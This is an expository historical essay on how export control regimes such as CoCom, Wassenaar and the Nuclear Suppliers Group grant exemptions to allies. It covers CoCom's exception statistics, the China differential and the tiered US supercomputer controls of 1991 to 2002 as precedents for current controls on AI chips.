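# Exemptions for Allies in Multilateral Export Control Regimes, from CoCom to AI Chips

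## Export control regimes and the kinds of exemption they allow

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. One country's controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same machine from a neighbour. Supplier states have therefore coordinated their controls since 1949, when the United States, Britain and France conceived CoCom, the committee that ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. Four such groups exist today. Participating governments have always allowed some sales that the general rule would have stopped, for the sake of an ally, a favoured outsider or a particular firm. Governments may need these exceptions to agree on common controls, but the exceptions may also cause those controls to break down. American controls on AI chips and the machines that make them have reopened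 this old question, because the United States now settles many of the exceptions with one government at a time.

### Licences and dual-use items

The basic tool of export control is the licence, which a company applies for before it ships. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat, the Vienna office that serves one of the four groups, officials deciding on an application may consider the destination and the security of its region, how sensitive the item is, who will use it and for what purpose. Most trade needs no licence, because each government publishes a control list of the items that require one, and a company can normally ship anything else freely.

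Dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, are harder to cover in a control list than weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives machine tools and lasers as examples. Before 1991, Iraq bought dual-use equipment that no nuclear control list then covered and used it to build the specialised nuclear equipment that the lists did cover.

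Almost anything has some military use, so export control regimes have to be selective about what they list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, first considers whether weapons programmes have sought an item and whether controlling it is feasible and useful. Its experts also consider how many suppliers there are and how much of the item ordinary industry uses. Even so, the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list has more than 1,000 entries, in categories ranging from special materials to electronics, computers and aerospace. In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its participants should also require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a nuclear explosive programme.

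### How a regime differs from a treaty

An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree on lists of items to control and on guidelines for licensing them. Unlike a treaty, it does not itself create legal obligations, which is why the Nuclear Suppliers Group refers to "participating governments" rather than "members". The agreement acquires legal force only when each government writes it into its own law. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), for example, open with "The Government of xxx", where each state fills in its own name, and the rest of the sentence records that government's decision to follow the text.

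Multilateral export control regimes rely mainly on two principles. Under the consensus rule, a regime can change its lists, guidelines or membership only if no participant objects. Under national discretion, each participant decides for itself whether to license a given export, so the regime determines what needs a licence but not who gets one. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), includes both principles, and the other regimes work in much the same way. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, takes no collective decisions on licence applications.

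This leaves room for undercutting, which means selling a buyer what another member has refused to sell it. The regimes treat it with different degrees of severity:

- In the Wassenaar Arrangement, one state's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A state that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal must tell the rest, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The notice can arrive after the licence has gone out.
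- Partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime must consult the refusing state before they even consider the sale. Participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group exchange notices of refusals on dual-use items for the same purpose.

Consultation does not give other members a veto. A government can still go ahead after hearing their objections, and no regime has a court or inspectorate to stop it.

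The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device, and has 48 participants. It covers nuclear material and equipment as well as dual-use items that could help build a bomb.

The Australia Group, which began in 1985, covers chemical and biological weapons. According to its *Activities*, all participants require licenses to export 89 precursor chemicals, along with specified pathogens and production equipment. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, calls the group's guidelines and lists de facto international standards, so their influence extends well beyond the participants.

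The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. It has 35 partners and concentrates on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and has 42 participating states. It covers conventional arms and the widest range of dual-use goods of any regime. These goods include electronics and computers, which makes it the regime most relevant to the current dispute over chips.

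The four regimes have many of the same members. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and most of the European Union as members of all four. Russia and India belong to three, and China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### American law on goods outside America

The regimes coordinate the controls that each state applies at its own border. The United States also claims authority over goods that have already left its territory and over some that never entered it. Many of the exemptions that allies now want are from this American law, so no regime can grant them.

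The simplest claim to jurisdiction abroad is a re-export control, under which a company needs a state's licence to sell that state's goods or technology onward from another country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the reach of the American export regulations, items of American origin remain subject to those regulations anywhere in the world. Whether a sale needs a licence still depends on the item, the destination and the customer.

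An American part inside a foreign machine is a harder case, and the de minimis rule deals with it by arithmetic:

share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished machine

If controlled American content makes up 25 per cent or less of a machine, American law does not apply to the machine for most destinations. The ceiling is 10 per cent for a short list of states that the United States embargoes or designates as sponsors of terrorism. For some sensitive goods there is no ceiling, and any controlled American content makes the whole machine subject to American law. American content is "controlled" only if it would need an American licence to go to the same destination as the machine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's calculation guidelines. The same machine can therefore count as 30 per cent American when sold to one country and zero per cent American when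 sold to another.

The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to foreign-made items produced with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. An item can qualify either as the direct product of specified American technology or software, or as the output of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. A chip made in an Asian factory can therefore fall under American law because of the tools used to make it. In August 2026 the regulations contained eleven versions of the rule, each with its own range of products and its own range of destinations, customers or uses.

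American export rules do not displace the law of the country where the factory is located. Under *Part 734*, a company that complies with American rules must still comply with foreign ones, and vice versa.

### Six forms of exemption

An exemption is a rule or decision that frees a named country, company or transaction from a control that would otherwise apply. In practice, exemptions take six forms.

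1. Permission for one sale to a controlled destination. CoCom's exceptions worked this way. The ordinary modern vehicle is the individual licence, which in the EU law that EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises covers one exporter and one end-user for up to two years.

2. Licence-free trade among members or close allies. The EU gives its exporters a standing authorisation for certain sales to ten countries, among them Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, so that a company need not apply each time. Membership of a regime does not bring this automatically. The partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime have affirmed that joining entitles nobody to another partner's technology.

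3. A waiver for a named outsider. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its participants sell to India's civil nuclear programme although India did not meet the group's normal condition, international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the decision was by consensus.

4. Relief from another state's extraterritorial law in return for equivalent controls, meaning an ally's own controls that the United States accepts as a substitute for applying American law. For certain advanced chipmaking equipment the American de minimis ceiling is zero, unless the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list. A footnote names Japan, which did so in July 2023, and the Netherlands, which followed in September 2024. The American equipment rule of December 2024 added a carve-out, an exemption written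 into a rule for named allies or partners, for 33 countries.

5. Authorisation of a named company. An EU global licence lets one exporter send several items to several countries and end-users. The company can also be the buyer, cleared in advance to receive a class of goods.

6. A negotiated quota for a partner state. Government A might promise government C that it will license forty machines a year, and no more. This form is foreign to the older regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by its own account, has no mechanism for limiting supply.

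### One machine, three countries

Suppose a company in country B builds a machine worth $10 million and wants to sell it to a buyer in country C. The machine contains $3 million of parts from country A, all of which A controls for export to C. A has a re-export control with a 25 per cent de minimis ceiling. A and B belong to the same regime, but C does not. A and B both normally refuse such sales to C.

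The parts may have needed A's licence to reach B in the first place. For the finished machine the company needs two more permissions. One is B's, because the machine leaves B. The other is A's, because 30 per cent is more than 25. Either government can stop the sale. Here is how each exemption changes that:

| Exemption | Whose permission the sale to C needs |
|---|---|
| Permission for one sale | A's and B's, each for this machine; under CoCom, the other members' as well |
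| Licence-free trade between A and B | A's and B's, as before; only the movement of parts from A to B becomes easier |
| Waiver for C | Every member's, once, to lift the common bar; then A's and B's under their own licensing |
| Relief for B in return for equivalent controls | B's alone |
| Authorisation of the manufacturer by A | B's for this machine; A has given its own in advance |
| Quota for C, agreed with A | B's and A's, but A has promised to say yes until C reaches the quota |

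B's permission appears in every row because no concession from A can replace B's own licence. When A grants relief in return for equivalent controls, B alone decides whether to license the machine, and A has to trust B to refuse when A would have refused.

The exemptions in the table also differ in who can grant them. A waiver from a regime's guidelines requires the consent of every participant. A can grant the last three alone or by agreement with one other government, and the rest of the regime may have no say. These are therefore quicker to arrange, but B has no vote on the quota A gives to C, and B's manufacturers may still have to follow a rule that A has relaxed for someone else.

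The manufacturer can avoid A's controls without an exemption by replacing $1 million of A's parts with parts from elsewhere, which lowers the share to 20 per cent and ends A's claim. Re-export controls thus give foreign companies a reason to buy less from the country that imposes them. A foreign direct product rule removes this option, at least until the manufacturer can also do without A's technology and tools.

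### What counts as fragmentation

Fragmentation is the loss of common control among suppliers that used to have it. It has four signs, some much easier to observe than others.

Diverging lists, where states that once controlled the same items come to control different ones, are the easiest to detect because governments publish their lists. Undercutting is harder for outsiders to detect because the Wassenaar Arrangement keeps its notifications confidential, so a case usually has to become public some other way. Rival exemptions appear when suppliers exempt different buyers from the same control without each other's agreement, as when one supplier exempts its ally and another exempts its own client.

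Finally, decisions can move to competing bodies. The Elcano Royal Institute proposes a coordination mechanism for like-minded suppliers alongside the four regimes, while China has taken its case for universal rules to the UN General Assembly. Proposals are weak evidence of such a move, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed in 2026 that the suggested alternatives had gained little support. A body in which states actually decide what they will control would be stronger evidence.

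Some differences between members are there by design. Two Wassenaar states can hold identical lists and reach opposite decisions about the same buyer without breaking the rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that this discretion lets members' practices diverge further over time. EU law also lets a member state require licences for items outside the common list, on grounds of public security or human rights. Divergent licences therefore suggest a problem only when they are so regular that a buyer refused by one member can expect to find another that will sell.

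A regime is deadlocked on an item when objections from one or more members keep it from adopting a control that the others want. Russia has used its veto to block additions to the control lists. The deadlock is only partial, because the Wassenaar Arrangement still agreed new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022, according to its Secretariat, and updated its controls on intrusion software in 2024, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Members can also keep applying the existing lists and telling each other about licence refusals. SIPRI judges that the regimes have continued to function despite the deadlock. The Wassenaar Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, but its members kept discussing controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there, and some then adopted such controls in national and EU law.

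Deadlock can lead to fragmentation, which would show up in those national controls. If several members adopt the same text at about the same time without a decision by the whole regime, their matching controls are called plurilateral, and the states that matter for that item still have a common control. If each government picks its own threshold and date, the lists diverge. In December 2024 the Wassenaar plenary could only note that members were acting nationally on quantum computing, because they had not reached consensus. That is evidence of deadlock, but it would be evidence of fragmentation only if the gap between two members' quantum controls were wide enough for a buyer to exploit.

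## CoCom and its exceptions, 1949–1994

Unlike today's regimes, CoCom let any member veto another's sale of the more sensitive listed goods to the Soviet bloc or China. A government that wanted an exception for one of its companies therefore had to ask all the other members. Officials' counts of these requests, along with four occasions when governments loosened or tightened the rules, provide unusually good evidence on whether exceptions weaken a common embargo.

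### An embargo without a treaty

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months. Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s.

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that CoCom's founders probably never wrote their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and CoCom could not punish those that did not. Secrecy probably helped hold it together. West German officials thought that CoCom would collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, partly because France would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

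CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members rarely argued over the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines, and divided them into three groups. Members embargoed the first group outright, sold the second only up to an agreed quantity, and sold the third freely as long as they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

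The lists were secret, but two researchers reconstructed the length of the embargo list from national lists and interviews. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 170 by August 1954 and stood at around 150 for most of the 1960s and 1970s. The biggest relaxations of the embargo therefore came from shortening the list, which freed every member's exporters at once, and not from exceptions.

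### Who had to agree to a sale

A listed item did not always need the consent of the other members. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American export controls, describes three levels of control within the industrial list:

- **National discretion.** For the least capable versions of a product, each government decided alone.
- **Favourable consideration.** The other members reviewed the sale, but they had agreed in advance on the kinds of product, buyer and use that they could approve.
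- **General exceptions.** Members presumed that the embargo applied, and a sale went ahead only if nobody objected.

The level depended on technical details such as a computer's speed, and governments sometimes interpreted the same specification differently. One member might think it could approve a machine's export at its own discretion, while another thought the export needed every member's consent.

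A company seeking a general exception first applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it sent the case to Paris, where delegates met every week. They had 18 days to decide, with an automatic extension of two weeks and further weekly extensions if the applicant's government agreed.

The United States broke these deadlines more often than any other country. Its State Department sent each foreign request to an interdepartmental committee and, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, based its position in Paris on that committee's unanimous agreement. A French company's sale therefore needed unanimous approval in both Washington and Paris. Some Europeans suspected that Washington was stalling to help American firms. A panel of experts looked for evidence of this on visits to Europe and Asia and found none, according to *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export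 Control System* (National Academies, 1987).

If CoCom did not approve an export, a government could still declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead. A State Department official estimated that this happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments handled awkward sales outside CoCom. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, it took the matter directly to allied leaders, and the United States and Japan later made a separate arrangement for supercomputers.

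### Requests, approvals and refusals

The Office of Technology Assessment published figures for four years in the 1970s:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Value approved | American share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | $119m | 41% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | $185m | 44% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | $162m | 43% |
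| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | $214m | 39% |

Members approved at least 96 per cent of the requests they decided in each of these years. CoCom was less lenient than that figure suggests, because governments did not submit requests that had no chance and withdrew some of the largest. In 1976 they withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the value of all 884 that CoCom approved. The withdrawn requests averaged about $5 million each, compared with about $180,000 for the approved ones. By value, CoCom approved only 36 per cent of what members requested in 1976 and 68 per cent in 1977.

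The United States was CoCom's strictest member and also its largest applicant for exceptions. It objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977, yet its own companies accounted for about half of the approved exceptions from 1971 to 1975, and again in 1978. Their share was probably so large because American firms led the world in computers, which made up more than half the value of approved exceptions in every year from 1974 to 1977.

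The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, more than tenfold even after inflation. Many of these exceptions were probably a substitute for a list change on which members could not agree, rather than a sign that the embargo was weakening. Members reviewed the list only every few years while computers improved constantly, so a limit that had once covered only advanced machines came to cover ordinary ones. Members then argued for ten years over where to set the new limit.

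Less is known about the exceptions CoCom granted in the 1980s because, as GAO noted in 1990, the U.S. government did not publish them. The National Academies panel reported in 1987 that the United States still filed most of the requests for exceptions, by then mainly for sales to China.

### The stricter China list, 1952–1957

During the Korean War the members set up a second committee, ChinCom, to run a stricter embargo on China and North Korea. In August 1954 they shortened the Soviet list but left the Chinese list unchanged, which widened the gap that officials called the China differential. A British company, for example, could sell some goods to Moscow that it could not sell to Beijing.

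In December 1955 the US National Security Council discussed a British decision to relax controls unilaterally, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations* records that Britain told Washington in January 1956 that it aimed to eliminate the whole differential within a year. Washington delayed any formal change, and members turned to exceptions instead. They asked to ship embargoed goods to China worth $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956, according to Kalijarvi (1957) in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*. Kalijarvi thought that this had seriously weakened the controls and that most members wanted them relaxed.

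On 30 May 1957, after three more weeks of talks, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would from then on use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. He predicted that most other members would do the same (Hansard, 1957). The differential ended that year. The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

This is the clearest case in CoCom's history of exceptions followed by the collapse of a common control, but the order of events suggests that the exceptions were more a symptom than a cause. Britain had decided to relax its controls before the surge of 1956, and it used exceptions to do gradually what Washington would not let it do all at once. The stricter list for China was also hard to defend on its merits. The CIA estimated that reducing controls on exports to China to the Soviet level would save China about $35 million in prices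 and transport costs, a gain consistent with China already being able to get many of the goods by a longer and more expensive route.

Some American officials feared wider damage to the controls. One argued, in a document published by the Office of the Historian, that if Washington was conciliatory towards Britain, other governments would stop believing it was serious about controlling trade at all. The exceptions did not spread to the Soviet list, however. A British minister told Parliament in July 1957 that Britain had used them for goods the Soviet bloc could already buy, and had made none for goods on the Soviet list except in very special circumstances or for trifling amounts, according to Hansard's *Trade with Russia and China* (1957). The Soviet list shrank from 181 items to 118 in 1958, and the quarrel over China may have made Washington readier to accept that, but the members made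 the cut together in a review of the whole list.

### No exceptions for Moscow, easier terms for Beijing

A second, smaller China differential followed in 1969, covering 42 items. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how it broke down as members competed for Chinese orders. By March 1975, only computers were still on the list.

One of those computers was the Cyber 172, which the French subsidiary of the American company Control Data agreed to sell to China in 1974 for oil exploration. Because the technology was American, the sale needed Washington's approval as well as CoCom's. Washington delayed it for more than a year over how to check that the Chinese army was not using the machine. China refused the inspections the United States had required of the Soviet Union. Eventually all sides accepted a technician on site for 18 months, and Washington approved the sale in October 1976. According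 to Gong, the approval encouraged France to push more computer exports to China, and Britain then pressed for looser controls so that its own companies would not fall behind.

By February 1979 the State Department wanted allies to raise sensitive sales to China directly with Washington, at the highest political level, and to keep any special arrangement out of CoCom's discussions. Japan complained that the United States and Britain were putting diplomacy ahead of CoCom's procedures.

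After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded the other CoCom members to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union on goods under the general embargo. In March 1980 the United States also proposed favouring China in licence reviews, and the other members agreed.

The refusal of exceptions for Moscow is the strongest evidence that exceptions can be cut back. Governments that had been approving hundreds a year stopped granting them for Moscow, and the policy lasted until 1989, the year Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Meanwhile, CoCom held its first meeting of ministers in 25 years and added machine tools, robotics and chipmaking equipment to its control list. Members also settled the argument about computers by removing the less powerful ones from the list, so some machines no longer needed an exception.

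The allies resisted American proposals to embargo large turnkey projects after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and to add oil and gas equipment to the list after Poland's government imposed martial law. The National Academies panel thought these proposals were meant more to punish Soviet behaviour than to limit Soviet military power, and that such proposals put agreement on the rest of the list at risk.

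Meanwhile, sales to China became much easier. In 1985 CoCom adopted what officials called the China Green Line, a set of technical limits below which a sale to China did not need full review. The limits were higher than those for any other embargoed country. West German officials had warned in 1979 that favouring China might make CoCom disintegrate, because CoCom could work only if it treated all communist countries alike. French officials had also objected.

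Despite this fear, the exemption for China did not spread to other buyers while the reason for it, China's quarrel with Moscow, applied only to China. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted in 1980 that China alone should benefit, and the Soviet bloc got no such treatment until June 1990, when CoCom made limited concessions to Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, whose communist governments had by then fallen. The exemption did grow for China itself, as members sold it more and better computers. The United States could also tighten the exemption again, and did so after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

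### Benefits for outsiders that adopted controls

CoCom also had to deal with non-members that made some of the goods on its list, such as Sweden, Switzerland and, by the 1980s, newly industrialised countries in Asia. Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act, the main American law on dual-use exports, offered these countries the same American licensing treatment as CoCom members if their controls were comparable in practice to CoCom's.

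The members agreed on five elements of an adequate system. A country had to:

1. issue import certificates and verify deliveries;
2. control the re-export of listed goods that came from CoCom countries;
3. control exports of listed goods that it made itself;
4. cooperate in checks before licensing and after shipment; and
5. cooperate in enforcement.

American officials granted the benefits in stages as a country made progress. By the end of 1990, Finland and Switzerland had every benefit except a proposed licence for trade among CoCom members. They could re-export American goods below the Green Line to China without American permission. Singapore had only two minor benefits. South Korea had signed an agreement in 1987 but did not ratify it until 1989, and it had not yet received any benefits. Hong Kong qualified for licence-free trade in most listed goods in 1992.

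The exemptions were meant to be extended to more countries, since each new one was supposed to bring another supplier under common control. It is less certain how much control Washington got in return. In 1987 the National Academies judged that no agreement came close to meeting the American criteria, and that most agreements with neutral European countries did not cover goods those countries made themselves. A buyer who was refused an American machine could still try to buy a Swiss one. Finland and Switzerland received wider benefits in 1988 and 1989, which suggests that Washington was more satisfied with them by then.

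The offer also came almost entirely from the United States. CoCom as a whole gave outsiders no economic benefit for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing. Most other members had little to offer because they rarely restricted sales of listed dual-use goods to non-communist countries.

### Three attempts to put pressure on allies

The Battle Act of 1951 required the United States to stop aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. The threat was substantial at first, since American aid to Western Europe had been about $6.3 billion in 1949, compared with $1.8 billion for Western Europe's entire trade with the East. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

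The United States never cut off any country's aid under the law. The president could waive the penalty for an ally on grounds of American security, and CoCom's approval of an exception helped to justify the waiver. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat of losing aid had deterred sales or whether presidents had preferred to avoid a quarrel. The United States published details of the sales for which it had waived the penalty, and the prospect of publicity may have discouraged some sales.

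In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for the Siberian pipeline, which would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. It applied American law to foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. Several of these companies had already signed contracts. Britain and France told their companies to deliver, and the administration lifted the sanctions in November.

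The pipeline went ahead, and American firms bore much of the cost. Caterpillar lost a contract for 200 pipelaying machines, worth about $100 million, and did not win back its Soviet business, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). General Electric kept its European customers, but the Italian and West German firms that had made its equipment under licence began to look for European suppliers or develop their own equipment.

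The result of the 1982 dispute was predictable from an embargo twenty years earlier. In 1962 the United States asked its allies not to sell large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan sold similar pipe, and the embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year. CoCom survived the 1982 dispute because its members still agreed on denying the Soviet Union militarily useful technology, but the dispute deepened European hostility to American re-export controls. In February 1986 the European Parliament advised member states to pass laws blocking those controls, modeled on an existing British law.

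In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines under a false description. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the electronic controls. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public in 1987. They resulted from smuggling and poor enforcement rather than an exemption, since CoCom was refusing all exceptions for such goods at the time.

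In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred the federal government from buying from either parent company. The law had exemptions, including some for defence goods and spare parts. Japan had already lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports in 1987, so the threat of penalties may have had more effect than the penalties themselves.

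The scandal also led members to examine one another's enforcement more closely. In January 1988 they set up a working group on a common standard of licensing and enforcement, and in June 1990 they promised to meet that standard in full by April 1991. Washington achieved more here than it had with the pipeline sanctions. A plausible reason is that Japan and Norway had already accepted the rule their companies broke, whereas the European governments had never agreed to stop the pipeline.

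### Why CoCom ended

The Warsaw Pact was falling apart by 1990, and European governments saw its members less as enemies than as customers in need of help. The National Academies found that many Europeans still wanted controls on the most advanced technology. In June 1990 CoCom agreed to replace its industrial list with a shorter "core list" of the most important items.

Two years later CoCom set up a forum with countries it had targeted, offering easier access to Western goods to those that introduced their own export controls. A British government file described in Nonproarchive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023) shows Britain supporting small procedural concessions at first. If reforms continued, CoCom might eventually stop treating these countries as targets. The exchange resembled section 5(k), but the offer now came from CoCom as a whole and went to former adversaries. CoCom dissolved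 on 31 March 1994, as the Federal Register (1994) records, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia, replaced it two years later.

CoCom had arguably already lost much of its effectiveness. By 1987 many members thought the control list was too long to enforce. Removing an item required unanimity, so a single member could keep a control that the others no longer supported and might then enforce carelessly. Exceptions had become more common through the 1970s, and those for China had become almost routine.

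The timing is evidence against the idea that accumulated exceptions destroyed CoCom. If they had, CoCom should have been weakest around 1979, after a decade in which exceptions grew in number and value. Instead, its members stopped making exceptions for Moscow, lengthened the list and admitted two new countries. CoCom ended only after the Soviet Union did. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment had expected CoCom to survive unless someone tried to change it drastically or events transformed allied foreign policy, as the end of the Cold War did.

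The two explanations partly overlap, because exceptions tended to increase when members felt less threatened and decrease when they felt more threatened. Exceptions multiplied for China after the Korean War and for the Soviet Union during the détente of the 1970s, then stopped for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. A growing number of exceptions was therefore a fair sign that members no longer agreed about the danger. The evidence that exceptions themselves did damage is weaker and comes mostly from the China trade, where approving one member's computer sale gave the others a reason to ask for the same.

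## Supercomputer controls and country tiers, 1984–2006

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports. CoCom already covered sales to the Soviet bloc and China, and the new arrangement extended controls to other buyers that might use the machines to design nuclear weapons or missiles. It is the closest precedent for today's controls on AI chips because two governments, rather than a whole regime, set the terms for exporting advanced computers.

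### An arrangement between two suppliers

Only American companies sold supercomputers until Japanese makers entered the market in the early 1980s. For the first seven years of their arrangement, the American and Japanese governments controlled a list of about ten named machines, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The terms were secret, and American companies settled the conditions of each sale informally with the Commerce Department. These companies complained that Japan enforced the guidelines loosely, which let Japanese firms sell where Americans could not, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998). Johnston still thinks the system worked until the mid to late 1980s, because early supercomputers were large, few and dependent on long-term support from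 the manufacturer, which made them hard to obtain and run in secret.

In June 1991 the two governments replaced the named machines with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This figure came from a formula applied to a computer's design and did not measure how fast the machine completed any particular task. Anything above the threshold counted as a supercomputer, and the conditions of sale depended on the destination:

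- The United States and Japan applied no controls to sales between themselves.
- Close allies such as Britain and France faced minimal conditions.
- Buyers in countries such as South Korea and Sweden needed a security plan.
- Buyers in a fourth group also needed a certificate from their own government.
- Restricted countries such as Iran had to meet every condition and could still expect a refusal.

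A security plan could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that audited the computer's use, and limits on who could work with it.

The United States and Japan each had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The White House press secretary announced that the two governments would consult before every sale to a country that raised security or proliferation concerns (Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*). The arrangement gave neither government the veto that members had in CoCom. They also hoped to enlist European countries whose companies were starting to make supercomputers, but in 1995 Goodman and colleagues still counted only the United States and Japan as supplier states.

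By 1993 some office workstations exceeded 195 MTOPS, and the Clinton administration proposed a threshold of 2,000. The two governments settled on 1,500. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a study for Congress, attributes the lower figure to Japanese protests, while Johnston attributes it to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The protests and the lobbying may both have contributed.

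The two countries disagreed again in 1995, when Washington wanted a much higher limit. Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995) opposed the change and quoted a State Department memo that proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" level. American companies suspected Japan of stalling to protect its own manufacturers. In December, American officials said the talks had succeeded and the new American policy would go ahead, but they would not say whether Japan had agreed to adopt it (Odessey, *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*, 1995).

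### The four tiers

President Clinton announced the new policy in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. It sorted the world into four tiers, an approach to which Washington returned in 2025 for AI chips. Officials placed countries by six criteria, which included weapons programmes, membership of export control regimes, the quality of national export controls and relations with the United States. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) sets out the result:

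| Tier | Countries | What they could buy without an American licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28: Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand | Any computer |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asia's ASEAN members, Poland, Hungary and South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Pakistan, Israel, the former Soviet Union and most of the Middle East | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, but only 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
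| 4 | 7: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Almost nothing |

The tiers did not simply follow alliances. South Korea, an American treaty ally, was in Tier 2, and Israel was in Tier 3.

The United States approved 395 supercomputer licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997, while exports rose from about 300 machines to more than 3,300. GAO cautioned that the rule change might not explain the whole shift. Between January 1996 and September 1997, 72 per cent of the machines went to Tier 1 and less than 6 per cent to Tier 3, so most of the trade that the policy freed was with allies.

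The exemption for Tier 1 depended on those allies not passing the computers on. American re-export controls still applied to the computers, but foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce those controls on computers that had left the United States without a licence. GAO could not establish whether any had been improperly re-exported.

In Tier 3, the exporter had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. Silicon Graphics, an American manufacturer, sold several computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory that said it wanted them for environmental science. According to Johnston, the computers ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, which was within the limit for civilian buyers but more than twice the limit for military buyers. The sale came to light in February 1997 because Russia's atomic energy minister boasted about it. After 17 computers reached a Russian weapons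 laboratory, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. An American computer also turned up at a Chinese military research institute in 1997 and was returned to the United States that November.

Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object and require a licence, and they had to check every such computer after delivery. They completed 104 of the 390 checks due on fiscal year 1998 exports, all with favourable results, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. A favourable result was weak evidence of civilian use, because inspectors could confirm a computer's location much more easily than its use. In China, which had refused all checks until 1998, more than 700 checks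 were outstanding by January 2002.

### The thresholds rise, 1996–2006

The United States raised its limits five times between 1999 and 2002:

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None | 85,000 |
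| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

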